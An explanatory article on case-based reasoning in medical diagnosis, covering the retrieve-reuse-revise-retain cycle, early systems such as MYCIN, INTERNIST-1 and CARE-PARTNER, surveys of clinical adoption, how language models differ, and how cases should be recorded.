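# Case-based reasoning in medical diagnosis and clinical decision support: history and lessons for AI systems

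## What case-based reasoning is and how it differs from other diagnostic software

Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and adapting their solutions where the new problem differs. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces the method to Roger Schank's work on human memory at Yale University. In the early 1980s, Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, wrote what may be the first CBR program, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Medical versions followed in the late 1980s, and most have dealt with diagnosis, according to the survey *Advancements and Trends in Medical Case-Based Reasoning* (Nilsson and Sollenborn, 2004).

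These programs are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient advice about a particular patient's diagnosis or care. The advice is often a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings (symptoms, physical signs and test results). A case is a stored record of one past patient's problem, its solution (a diagnosis, a treatment or both) and, where known, the outcome. The case base is the collection of cases that the system searches.

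### One patient, four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divided case-based reasoning into four steps called retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough, breathlessness, a sharp pain when she breathes in and a swollen left calf. She is allergic to penicillin. The hospital's case base includes a man with pneumonia who had all her symptoms except the swollen calf. It also includes a woman with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) who had the breathlessness, the pain and the swollen calf, but no fever or cough.

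In the **retrieve** step, the program compares the new patient with each stored case using a similarity measure, a rule or formula that scores how alike two cases are. If all five findings count equally, the pneumonia case matches on four and scores 0.8, while the embolism case scores 0.6, so the program retrieves the pneumonia case. The result depends heavily on the weights. If the designer gives the calf finding three times the weight of each other finding, the scores become 4/7 (0.57) and 5/7 (0.71), and the program retrieves the embolism case instead. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes such weighted averages as common practice, but adds that several researchers doubt the assumption that the most similar case is also the most useful one.

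**Reuse.** The program copies the diagnosis of pneumonia. It cannot copy the treatment, because the man received amoxicillin, a penicillin, so a rule in the program substitutes doxycycline. Changing a retrieved solution to fit the new patient is called adaptation. In simple classification tasks there is no adaptation, and the program just copies the old label.

In the **revise** step, someone has to find out whether the answer is right. The physician notices the calf, orders a scan and finds a clot, then changes the diagnosis from pneumonia to pulmonary embolism and the treatment to an anticoagulant. A physician who had accepted pneumonia despite the calf would have shown overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement or other evidence would have been better. Aamodt and Plaza note that this testing usually happens outside the software, and that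 the result of a treatment may take from a few hours to several months to appear. The system can store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as unevaluated.

In the **retain** step, the program adds the woman's findings, the corrected diagnosis and the outcome to the case base. It can also keep the failed first answer as a warning. The next patient with the same five findings will match her case with a score of 1.0.

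General medical knowledge can support any of these steps. Aamodt and Plaza say this knowledge can be a model of anatomy with causal links between disease states, or a set of rules, and that some systems may have almost none. Some systems merge many similar patients into a prototype, a generalised case that summarises them, and compare the new patient with prototypes instead of individual cases. This speeds up the search but loses detail about individual patients.

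Few medical systems perform all four steps of the cycle. Schmidt and Gierl (2000), in *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems*, called attempts to do so "rather exceptional" and described programs that only retrieve similar cases and show them to the physician. A buyer considering a "case-based" product should therefore ask which of the four steps it performs.

### Rules, probabilities, disease profiles and causal models

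Programmers first tried other ways of putting medical knowledge into a computer. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used if-then rules. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, described its task as selecting antibiotics for bacteraemia, or bacteria in the blood. One of the rules printed by Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, has four conditions: the organism's identity is uncertain, its stain is gram-negative, its shape is a rod and it is aerobic. If all four hold, the program concludes that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria, with a certainty factor of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Such a rule covers patients nobody has seen yet, whereas a single case covers only one patient.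 But the program keeps no records of the patients from whom the expert learned the rule, so a doctor who doubts the 0.8 can't look them up. Pantazi, Arocha and Moehr (2004), in *Case-based medical informatics*, use allergies to illustrate the difference between general and individual knowledge. General knowledge includes the fact that a drug may cause an allergic reaction, while individual knowledge includes the fact that a certain person reacted to it, and how. General knowledge takes less room to store but leaves more doubt about whether it fits a particular patient.

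In the early 1970s, a group at the University of Leeds developed a statistical program for acute abdominal pain that computed probabilities from patient records. Such programs usually use Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 40 of 100 past patients had appendicitis and 60 had pain for which doctors found no cause, and that the pain had moved to the lower right side in 30 of the 40 and 12 of the 60. A new patient with that finding then has a probability of appendicitis of 30/42, or about 71 per cent. For each further finding, the program multiplies in further proportions, assuming that findings occur independently of each other within any one disease. The program uses past patients only as counts, so a doctor cannot look up any of those 30 patients. The same records could also be used for case-based reasoning. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (2018), a mid-1990s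 study that its publisher later put online, compared several methods on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin. Matching each patient to her "nearest neighbours" was at least as accurate as Bayes' theorem with the independence assumption. The study preferred matching for clinical use because of its greater accountability.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, used disease profiles to cover all of internal medicine. A disease profile lists the findings that a disease produces. It differs from a prototype because it is compiled from the literature or experts, not from single patients. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported over 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings, the product of 15 person-years of work. Each finding in a profile has two numbers. The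 evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rates how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, rates how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, the import, rates how important it is to explain the finding in any patient who has it.

The program turns these numbers into points. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1, which adds 4 points, and recent drinking has an evoking strength of 2, which adds 10. Fever has a frequency of 4, so its absence subtracts 15. On those three findings alone, a jaundiced patient who has been drinking but has no fever scores 4 + 10 − 15 = −1. The program also deducts points for every finding that the disease does not explain. It then ranks the diseases and groups the leader with its competitors. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of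 them does alone; if they explain more together, the patient may have both.

The Pittsburgh group had begun with a causal model, a representation of how disease produces findings in the body. In heart failure, for example, a weak left ventricle lets pressure build up in the veins of the lungs, so fluid leaks into the lungs and the patient becomes breathless. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recounts that the group gave up this approach after a year. Running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and the search for a single explanation never settled on an answer when a patient had two diseases or one irrelevant finding. In principle, a causal model can account for a patient unlike any seen before, an ability CBR lacks. Causal models and CBR can also be combined. CASEY, a heart-failure program of the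 late 1980s, used stored cases largely to avoid running its slow causal model for every patient.

The best-known early diagnostic programs, MYCIN, the Leeds system and INTERNIST-1, were not case-based, because none of them worked by looking up a similar past patient. Their record still bears on CBR because the builders of both kinds of system had to describe patients in terms a computer could compare, keep the knowledge current and persuade doctors to use the result. Miller gives an example of how hard it is to describe patients. One patient has pain around the navel that moves to the lower right within hours, followed by fever, which suggests appendicitis. Another has had pain on the lower right and fever for a long time and later develops pain around the navel, which suggests Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. INTERNIST-1 received almost identical lists for the two, differing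 only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic". A case base that records findings as a plain list would also lose the order of events. These programs also offer more history to learn from. Work on INTERNIST-1 and its successor went on for some four decades from 1971, whereas most of the eleven case-based systems in Nilsson and Sollenborn's table had stayed in research.

### What a language model does with a patient

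A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. When a physician types in the description of the woman with the swollen calf, the software splits the text into words and pieces of words and turns each into numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many current models first produce a long stretch of intermediate reasoning in the same way. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Developers adjusted these during training on text that typically includes medical writing, and then adjusted them further using human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. The answer may well be a good differential diagnosis with pulmonary embolism at the top, but the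 model produces it without searching any file of patients.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search that gives a language model documents or cases to use in its answer. A separate program typically converts every text in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar content have similar embeddings. It does the same with the new patient's description, finds the texts with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. If the collection contains guidelines and journal articles, the system resembles a doctor consulting a textbook. If it contains records of past patients, the system performs the first half of CBR, because the search retrieves cases and the model reuses them.

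Unlike most of the older systems, the model can adapt a retrieved answer to an allergy or a different age without anyone having written a rule for that. The drawback is that nobody can read the rule it applied.

Unlike a case-based system, a language model has no separate record of each patient to open, correct or delete. It may have processed thousands of published case reports, but training blends their influence into the same parameters. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but a physician cannot get a list of the patients behind a diagnosis, as one can with a case base. If a model without retrieval mentions "a similar patient", that patient may not exist.

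The second half of the cycle is often missing as well. In the basic arrangement, nothing checks the answer against what later happened to the patient, so there is no revise step unless the clinician or the hospital adds one. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters either. Some products save notes from one conversation to the next, but a note becomes a usable case only when somebody adds the confirmed diagnosis and the outcome. A hospital can build all this around a language model, with a clinician confirming each case before it enters the searchable collection, but that is extra work beyond buying the model.

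### Claims for and against

Lothar Gierl and Rainer Schmidt, who built several medical CBR systems in Germany, set out five advantages of the method in 1998, which Nilsson and Sollenborn pass on:

- CBR resembles the way physicians reason about patients.
- It makes experience explicit, so a system can adjust to a particular clinic or surgeon.
- It draws on real cases, even ones that nobody fully understands, where a rule-based system depends on the subjective knowledge of one or more experts.
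- It acquires knowledge as it goes along, case by case, and can generalise from the cases.
- Hospitals already store patient records electronically, which makes it easier to connect a CBR system to them.

These are claims about what the method should be good at, and some look weaker on inspection. Psychological studies find that people draw on earlier problems when they solve new ones. But Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that human recall depends more on surface features than on deeper similarities, unlike retrieval in most CBR systems. They add that programs that compare simple lists of features are unlikely to be good models of human thinking. Even if a program did reason like a doctor, its diagnosis could still be wrong.

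The claim about acquiring knowledge holds only if someone revises the diagnoses before they are stored. If the hospital had stored the woman's first diagnosis, the next patient with the same findings would have matched her case perfectly and received the same wrong diagnosis. Nilsson and Sollenborn themselves say that existing records need varying degrees of modification. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that if electronic health records are to serve as a case base, designing the records will involve the problems of designing a case base.

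Nilsson and Sollenborn also list disadvantages, the first of which is adaptation. A medical case often has too many features for anyone to write rules for every way two patients may differ, and only one of the eleven systems in their table adapted its solutions to any real extent. Schmidt and Gierl called adaptation the "bottleneck", although they advocate case-based reasoning.

Another disadvantage is that a growing case base may not become steadily more reliable overall, because a new case improves the answers only for patients who resemble it. The last disadvantage is that a system has no relevant case to draw on unless a suitable one is already in the case base. A program that returns the nearest case will do so however poor the match, unless its designers have set a minimum score.

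## The medical systems built since the 1980s and what became of them

The first medical case-based programs appeared in the United States in 1987 and 1988 and grew out of research on human memory. In 1977 Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday events using scripts, mental outlines of familiar situations. Someone who knows how a restaurant visit usually goes can infer that a diner who ordered fish and paid the bill ate it. Schank then studied how one event reminds people of another. Janet Kolodner's programs stored events under general patterns, so that they could find an earlier event similar to a new one.

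*Medical applications in case-based reasoning* (Holt, Bichindaritz and colleagues, 2006) lists four medical programs from 1987 and 1988. SHRINK (1987), by Janet and Robert Kolodner, dealt with psychiatry. PROTOS (1987) classified hearing disorders, and CASEY (1988) dealt with heart failure. Roy Turner's MEDIC (1988) diagnosed patients who were short of breath, using schematic knowledge related to Schank's scripts. The paper does not report how many cases SHRINK or MEDIC held, or whether any clinic used them.

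European groups joined in during the 1990s with programs for pneumonia and high blood pressure, and a German system, ICONS, for antibiotic treatment in intensive care. Isabelle Bichindaritz's MNAOMIA (1995) worked in psychiatry, like SHRINK, but could switch between diagnosis, treatment planning and help with clinical research. Its size is also unknown, as is whether it was ever used clinically. Bichindaritz later refined the design in CARE-PARTNER, a much larger system in Seattle.

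### Poisonings in Moscow

INRECA, a European Union research project, produced general-purpose CBR software in the 1990s. Its successor, INRECA+, tried the software on data from the Russian Toxicology Information and Advisory Center in Moscow. One expert in the centre's call room handled 10 to 30 poisonings a day, of which three to five required complex decisions. The program was meant to identify the poison in less than a minute from what an ambulance doctor could observe. *Case-based reasoning for medical decision support tasks* (Althoff, Bergmann and colleagues, 1998) describes a case base of 459 poisonings by eight substances, among them alcohol, barbiturates and the insecticide malathion. Each case had 86 attributes, including pulse, pupil size and the smell of the patient's breath. The builders deliberately left out laboratory results, because a doctor who has them no longer needs the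 program.

In tests on the stored records, the CBR program named the right poison in 89.3 to 93.8 per cent of cases, depending on the sample. A decision tree, which applies a fixed series of questions learned from the same records, was right in 78.5 to 86.6 per cent. A method that specialists had tuned for poisonings did slightly better, at 92.0 to 96.0 per cent, but took far more work to develop. The CBR program's results are good for untuned software, but it had only eight answers to choose from, and the hardest real calls involved combinations of poisons.

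Althoff and colleagues planned to test the system first with novice physicians and then with experienced ones, before installing a pilot version for an expert in a call centre. In 1998 they still called it an initial prototype, and it is unknown whether it got any further. But doctors were willing to use a computer for this task. Hospital residents in Rouen, France, had used the expert system SETH every day since April 1992 when answering telephone calls about poisonings.

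### Transplant patients in Seattle

A team at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center built CARE-PARTNER, the most ambitious of these systems, between 1996 and 2000 to help look after patients who had gone home after a stem cell transplant. Until then, a local doctor or nurse with a question had to telephone a nurse at the centre, who asked a specialist and passed the answer back. *Synergistic case-based reasoning in medical domains* (Marling, Montani and colleagues, 2013) describes how CARE-PARTNER answered these questions online. It interpreted test results, ranked possible diagnoses, proposed further tests and treatment, and linked to guidelines and textbook passages.

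The team could not draw cases from the centre's patient database because it lacked treatments and most signs and symptoms, so they spent more than two years writing prototypes instead. Each of the 91 prototypes, called clinical pathways, contained a list of findings and plans for confirming the diagnosis and for treatment. The plans had if-then branches so the program could fit them to a patient. The team also had to compile a vocabulary that included 1,109 diseases, 1,152 laboratory tests and 2,684 medications.

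Two expert clinicians rated the system's advice on 163 contacts from the records of three patients. They found that 82.2 per cent of it met all standards, 12.3 per cent was adequate and 5.5 per cent failed. Diagnosis was the weakest part, with 11 failures in 68. The share of acceptable advice rose to 98.6 per cent for the third patient, which the builders took as a sign that the system was learning. With only three patients in the test, the rise could also mean that the third was easier.

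A failure rate of a few per cent is serious here because complications of a transplant can kill quickly, and a local doctor who rarely sees them may not notice even a severe mistake in the advice. The builders had in mind the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults had caused fatal overdoses, and they added a safety module that referred difficult cases to a specialist. By 2013 CARE-PARTNER was no longer an active project, but Bichindaritz carried its ideas into Mémoire, a framework for exchanging case bases between institutions.

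### Drugs, epidemics and chronic illness

Auguste (2001) advised on whether to give an Alzheimer's patient a neuroleptic drug for behavioural problems. Nilsson and Sollenborn describe two parts. The case-based part compared the patient with earlier ones and decided for or against a drug. Rules then chose one of five drugs, provided there was no obstacle such as an allergy. Someone had to extract about 100 features by hand from each patient's chart. The case base held only 28 patients, so even the closest match could differ from the new patient in many ways.

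TeCoMED, by Rainer Schmidt and Lothar Gierl, forecast waves of influenza. Its cases were earlier influenza seasons, not individual patients. The program converted percentage changes into seven grades, from "enormous decrease" to "enormous increase", and looked for earlier seasons with a similar course. A small software company put the program's warnings on the web pages of a health insurance scheme and a German state's health authority.

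Most later projects dealt with chronic conditions, which produce a steady supply of measurements. Stefania Montani and colleagues combined cases, rules and a model of the patient to adjust insulin treatment in diabetes. They argued that rules cannot cover every exception and that a case base is usually too small, so each method should fill the other's gaps. The 4 Diabetes Support System, begun in Ohio in 2004 for patients with insulin pumps, still lacked a definitive clinical trial in 2013. selfBACK, a phone app that tailors self-care advice to users with back pain, was tested in a randomised trial.

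The table below draws on Nilsson and Sollenborn, Holt and colleagues, Althoff and colleagues, Marling and colleagues, and *Case-Based Reasoning Systems in the Health Sciences*, a 2011 survey by Begum, Ahmed and colleagues. A single year is the year of a main publication. A dash means that these works do not give the information.

| System | Year | Medical task | Cases | Combined with | Routine use |
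|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRINK | 1987 | Psychiatry | — | — | — |
| PROTOS | 1987 | Hearing disorders | — | — | — |
| CASEY | 1988 | Heart failure | — | Causal model, rules | — |
| MEDIC | 1988 | Breathlessness | — | Schemas | — |
| GS.52 | 1994 | Dysmorphic (malformation) syndromes | — | Prototypes | Yes |
| MNAOMIA | 1995 | Psychiatry | — | — | — |
| CARE-PARTNER | 1996–2000 | Care after stem cell transplant | 4,000 | Rules, document search | To some extent; inactive by 2013 |
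| INRECA poisoning system | 1998 | Identifying a poison | 459 | Decision-tree learning | Prototype in 1998; later use unknown |
| Image segmentation (Perner) | 1999 | Brain scans in dementia | 1,000 | — | Planned |
| Auguste | 2001 | Neuroleptics in Alzheimer's disease | 28 | Rules | No |
| Diabetes system (Montani) | 2001 | Insulin treatment | 150 | Rules, patient model | To some extent |
| TeCoMED | 2002 | Influenza forecasts | 3,000 | Trend analysis | Largely |
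| Fungi identification (Perner) | 2003 | Airborne fungi in microscope images | 100 | None | Largely |
| Haemodialysis system (Montani) | 2003 | Quality of dialysis sessions | 1,000 | None | No |
| Stress diagnosis (Nilsson) | 2003 | Stress disorders from sensor signals | 20 | Signal processing | No |
| Gene finding (Costello) | 2003 | Locating genes in DNA | 948 | None | No |
| WHAT | 2003 | Teaching exercise prescription | 25 | Rules | No |
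| FM-Ultranet | 2003 | Fetal malformations on ultrasound | 130 | None | No |
| 4 Diabetes Support System | 2004 onwards | Insulin pump treatment | 80 | Rules, machine learning | No |
| GerAmi | 2008 | Work schedules in elderly care | — | Software agents | Commercialised |

### What the builders reported

Eleven of these rows come from Nilsson and Sollenborn, who read publications on medical CBR from roughly 1998 to 2003, then wrote to the builders to ask for missing details, including whether the system was in everyday use and whether anyone had tried to sell it. Two systems were "largely" in everyday use, two were "to some extent", one was planned to be, and six were not. Only TeCoMED and the fungi program had been commercialised, and only to some extent.

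The two most used systems were TeCoMED, which predicted epidemics for a region, and the fungi program, which identified spores under a microscope. Neither advised doctors about patients, and their builders reported that neither was safety-critical. Of the four systems with some safety constraint (CARE-PARTNER, Auguste, WHAT and FM-Ultranet), only CARE-PARTNER had any everyday use.

Nearly all of the eleven systems were narrow, so narrowness doesn't explain why some succeeded. Auguste, for example, answered questions about a single class of drugs and never entered everyday use. The size of the case base doesn't clearly separate the successful systems from the rest either. The three smallest, with 20 to 28 cases, went unused, but the fungi program succeeded with 100, while the haemodialysis system had 1,000 and wasn't in everyday use. The form of the input may be a better explanation. Influenza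 figures and microscope images reach a computer in a regular format, whereas Auguste needed a person to read each chart. With so few systems, this is only a plausible guess, and it doesn't fit the haemodialysis system, which received its measurements from the dialysis machine.

Begum and colleagues repeated the exercise for systems published from 2004 onwards. They found 34 and sent their authors a questionnaire, which 24 answered. Case bases ranged from 10 cases to 1,548,122. Almost every project had produced a working prototype and many had tested it in a clinical setting, but day-to-day use was "not so common". Only two had succeeded commercially: Petra Perner's image analysis software and GerAmi, which planned staff schedules and kept patient information up to date in care homes. Again, neither recommended a treatment to a doctor. In an earlier version covering 22 systems, *An Overview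 on Recent Medical Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, Begum, Ahmed and colleagues named the same two successes and noted that more than half of the systems were intended for the market.

Both surveys depend on what builders chose to report. "Largely" and "to some extent" have no agreed meaning, and neither survey counted users or consultations, so it is hard to tell how much a system was used. For example, Nilsson and Sollenborn write that Perner's image segmentation program "was used" in a radiology department at the University of Halle, but their table lists everyday use as "planned". Ten of the 34 authors to whom Begum and colleagues sent a questionnaire never replied, and someone whose project has ended may be less inclined to answer. A search of the research literature would also miss companies that sell software without publishing papers. The survey answers also cannot show whether patients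 fared better.

A single questionnaire also doesn't show how long use lasted. Nine years later, Marling and colleagues described three of the projects in the 2004 table. CARE-PARTNER had gone from some everyday use to none. The haemodialysis project, by then called RHENE, had grown to 10,388 dialysis sessions and could search them in under a second. Marling and colleagues report tests of its speed and retrieval, but not of its use on the ward. Work on the stress system had ended in 2011 after tests in which it classified over 80 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 73 per cent for a senior clinician.

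Later reviews measured other things but are no more encouraging. El-Sappagh and Elmogy (2016), in *Medical Case Based Reasoning Frameworks*, state that "there are no real systems acceptable to physicians". This statement introduces the problem the review addresses and is not the result of a poll of physicians. The review then scores 38 articles, 23 of them medical, against 18 technical criteria. Taken literally, the statement also conflicts with the reports of everyday use above, including Althoff and colleagues' statement that GS.52 was in practical use.

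*The Use of Computer-Assisted Case-Based Reasoning to Support Clinical Decision-Making* (Noll, Schaaf and Storf, 2022) examined 66 studies published since 2011. Cancer was the most common subject, with 25 studies. Experts had validated only 16 of the systems, and only nine studies dealt with exchanging data with other software, which a hospital would need to connect a system to its patient records. The review was based on publications and does not count the systems in routine use.

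### Case-based reasoning inside other methods

Other methods may have absorbed CBR, so the small number of systems in use does not prove that it failed. The surveys offer some support for this. In 2004, six of the ten systems whose builders answered the question combined CBR with something else, and by 2011 almost all did. The 4 Diabetes Support System, for example, uses rules to detect problems in a patient's blood glucose, machine learning to assess how much it fluctuates, and stored cases only to look for a remedy. One could fairly call such a program case-based, rule-based or statistical.

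Statisticians also draw on the records of similar patients, without calling it CBR. One technique finds the past patients most similar to the new one and fits a statistical model to that group alone. In 2014 Christopher Longhurst, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah proposed a "green button" in electronic health records that would let a doctor see how similar patients had fared under different treatments. This is close to CBR's retrieve step, except that the doctor receives a summary of a group rather than a single case to adapt.

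Noll and colleagues found that research on CBR for clinical decisions had stagnated since 2011, while research on artificial intelligence for the same purpose had grown strongly. *Health Recommender Systems Development, Usage, and Evaluation from 2010 to 2022*, a review of software that recommends health measures, counted six case-based studies, 20 rule-based ones and 16 hybrids. These publication counts could mean that researchers abandoned the method or that they kept using it under other names.

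However, absorption does not explain why Auguste never reached the clinic or why CARE-PARTNER stopped, and both were already hybrids. Althoff and colleagues wrote in 1998 that many companies used CBR daily to diagnose technical faults, while medicine lagged behind. This suggests that some of the obstacles lay in medicine, where records are incomplete and mistakes can kill, and would have held back other kinds of program too. The surveys cannot show whether this is true because they include no medical systems built by other methods for comparison.

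Programs built on language models now use the retrieve step too. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) covers programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, and it cites case-based systems for data science and for writing computer code. Stored cases help these programs much as they helped CASEY, because the program doesn't have to work out every problem from scratch.

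*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) presents Dr. CaBot, an AI diagnostician built around clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons aloud through a puzzling case before a pathologist reveals the answer. Its builders report that language models now rival expert physicians at diagnosis from text. Dr. CaBot searches about 3.5 million papers from 204 clinical journals, of which 47 per cent have an abstract. The builders removed the abstracts of the published conference cases because they could have given away the answers, so the search retrieves mostly medical literature rather than cases.

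Work on the full four-step cycle has also continued. *CogCBR*, a 2026 framework, screens people for neurodegenerative diseases such as Parkinson's by comparing wearable-sensor recordings of their walking with stored cases. It focuses on the two steps that earlier clinical systems mostly neglected. Its revise step includes an estimate of confidence in each answer, and its retain step includes a procedure for deciding which cases are worth keeping.

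## Choosing and recording the cases

Builders of medical case-based systems have used "case" to mean different things. A case was one poisoning in the Moscow system, one dialysis session in the haemodialysis system and one influenza season in TeCoMED. For general diagnosis, a case is usually a patient, a visit or an episode of illness, and the choice affects what the system retrieves.

### A patient, a visit or an episode

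Suppose the physician in the earlier example had overlooked the swollen calf and sent the woman home with antibiotics for pneumonia. Two days later she comes back, and a scan shows the clot. A system that stores visits has two cases with nearly the same findings, one with the wrong diagnosis. A system that stores patients has one case, which also contains her broken wrist from ten years ago and everything else in her file. A system that stores episodes has one case, which runs from her first symptom to the confirmed diagnosis. The episode is usually the best unit for diagnosis, but hospital computers file most records by visit, so someone has to decide which visits belong together.

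Chronic illness has no natural end point, so the builders of the 4 Diabetes Support System, the Ohio program for patients with insulin pumps, defined a case as one problem in controlling blood glucose, such as low glucose during the night. One patient could supply several cases. A program may then do well when tested on a patient partly because it already holds other cases from the same person. The builders had this concern about their first test, and they excluded the original patients from the next one.

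What doctors know about a case also changes during the episode. Miller describes diagnosis as a process in which doctors gather findings, sometimes over a long time, and may try a treatment to see whether the patient responds. The finished record includes results, such as the scan that settled the diagnosis, that a newly arrived patient doesn't have yet, so comparing the two is misleading. The Leeds group met this problem with abdominal pain, where a case that is puzzling in the evening may be obvious by morning. For its 1971 trial, the group entered only what the registrar, a doctor in specialist training, had found on first seeing the patient. If a case base records the time of every finding, the program can compare a new patient with what doctors knew about an earlier one at the same stage.

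### Findings that two doctors record in the same way

A finding is useful only if different doctors mean the same thing by it. As Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds checked whether clinicians differed in how they interpreted each item it might use, a problem known as observer variation. The group dropped the items on which clinicians differed widely and defined the rest precisely. Even so, the clinicians could not agree on the data for two of the 304 patients in the trial, and the program made no diagnosis for them.

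Clinicians in Leeds wrote the findings on a structured form, and a research assistant initially typed them into the computer. The clinicians' own diagnoses seem to have improved when they used the form. Hasman thinks this was because the form led them to collect more relevant information. When people test a case-based system, a new form may likewise account for some of the improvement they credit to the software.

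When other hospitals adopted the program, their doctors understood some of the defined terms differently, and Hasman warns that using it under those conditions could be dangerous. The clinicians needed training before using it. A hospital that buys a case base from elsewhere has the same problem. If its doctors write "guarding" (tensing of the abdominal muscles when someone presses on them) for what the original doctors called "rigidity", the program will retrieve the wrong patients without any sign of an error.

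INTERNIST-1 used a fixed word order to keep its terms consistent. Each entry gave the site first, then the nature of the finding, then any qualifiers, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". Contributors had to reuse existing terms wherever they could, but the list still grew to about 5,000. A long list allows precise descriptions but makes it harder for a busy doctor to find the right entry.

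A case record also needs to distinguish a finding that is absent from one that nobody checked. If INTERNIST-1 had treated a missing temperature as "no fever", it would have wrongly lowered the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Each finding therefore needs at least three possible values: present, absent and unknown.

Every additional finding takes up somebody's time. The desktop version of the Leeds program took a clinician about five minutes per patient. Hasman considers that far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day and would therefore spend 75 to 100 minutes on the program.

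### Time and severity

INTERNIST-1's lists for appendicitis and Crohn's disease are nearly identical. Recording when each finding began solves this problem. The table below gives invented onset times for two such patients.

| Finding | Patient with appendicitis | Patient with Crohn's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Pain around the navel | 14 hours before arrival | 2 days before arrival |
| Pain on the lower right | 8 hours before arrival | 5 months before arrival |
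| Fever | 4 hours before arrival | 5 months before arrival |

The two columns differ only in the times. A program can use the times to detect that the pain moved from the navel to the lower right in one patient and began on the lower right in the other, and to distinguish hours from months.

Severity caused similar trouble. A patient who coughs up a streak of blood and one who coughs up a cupful both have the finding "coughing blood", but they need very different care. After a 1982 evaluation exposed these weaknesses, Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, began work on new algorithms to handle time, severity and the location of disease in the body. These algorithms required much more detailed disease profiles. Jack Myers, the physician who led the work on the profiles, found that medical publications had essentially no common way of describing how an illness develops or how severe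 it becomes, and few reports of patient series tried to describe either. According to Miller, Myers said he had already spent a person-decade on the profiles and did not have a person-century left for the new ones. He and Miller kept the old format for the program's successor, QMR.

Case-based reasoning makes it easier to represent how a disease develops over time. A case needs only the course of appendicitis in one patient, whereas a disease profile needs its usual course, which requires consistent descriptions across many publications. But someone must have recorded the timing of that patient's illness.

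Frequent measurements produce so much detail that the program has to summarise them. The Ohio group had rules for detecting high and low blood glucose when it met a patient whose glucose bounced between the two. Marling, Wiley and colleagues report in *The 4 Diabetes Support System* that several attempts to write a rule for this pattern failed, although physicians recognised it at once on a graph. The group asked two physicians to sort 218 graphs by whether the glucose was excessively variable. For each graph, it calculated the size of the swings between peaks and troughs, the total distance the line travelled in a day and the number of significant swings. A statistical program that learned from these three numbers agreed with the physicians 85 per cent of the time. The group could calculate these measures only because it had kept the original readings instead of storing each day as "high",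 "low" or "normal".

### The outcome and the confirmed diagnosis

One of the Ohio cases, which Marling and colleagues print in simplified form, shows what recording the outcome adds to a case. A patient who had not eaten a snack before bed had dangerously low blood glucose all night and woke feeling "totally out of it". Her physicians advised a snack every evening and a lower overnight dose of insulin from her pump. The recorded outcome was that she ate mixed nuts and crackers and changed the pump setting, and that her readings over the following weeks showed the problem had gone.

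Without the last part, the case would show only what some physicians once recommended. Knowing that the patient followed the advice is also useful, since a treatment she never took could not have failed or succeeded. Even so, she changed her diet and her insulin at the same time, so the next physician cannot tell from the case whether either change alone would have been enough.

Outcomes are often missing for a reason, since a patient who does not return may have recovered, died or gone to another hospital. A system that counts missing outcomes as successes will accumulate cases in which nobody checked whether the treatment worked.

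The diagnosis needs similar care, because a record may contain several. In the Leeds trial, the diagnosis on admission matched the final one in only 44.8 per cent of patients, so a case base built from admission diagnoses would have been wrong more often than right. The group chose abdominal pain partly because surgeons usually establish the diagnosis by operating, and it left out one patient whose appendicitis remained in doubt after the operation. Excluding such patients makes a case base cleaner, but it also gives the false impression that every patient gets a clear diagnosis.

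Almost half of the Leeds patients, 149 of 304, had a final diagnosis of "non-specific abdominal pain". This group included people whose pain went away by itself, people whose surgeons found nothing, and a few with conditions that needed no surgery, such as a urinary infection. The label was good enough for deciding whether to operate, but it would be a poor guide to treating the infection.

For many illnesses, surgery cannot confirm the diagnosis, and the final diagnosis is a specialist's opinion. A case should therefore record who made the diagnosis and on what basis, such as surgery, a laboratory test, follow-up or judgement alone. A physician can then give less weight to a matching case whose diagnosis nobody confirmed.

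### Patient data against doctors' estimates

All this recording takes a lot of work, and in the early 1970s several researchers hoped to avoid it by asking experienced clinicians to estimate the probabilities. D. J. Leaper and colleagues in Leeds tested the idea in 1972 by running the abdominal pain program twice on the same 472 patients, changing only the probabilities. The first run used probabilities calculated from the records of 600 real patients, and the second used clinicians' estimates. Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the estimates, and that the group concluded it still needed large surveys of real patients.

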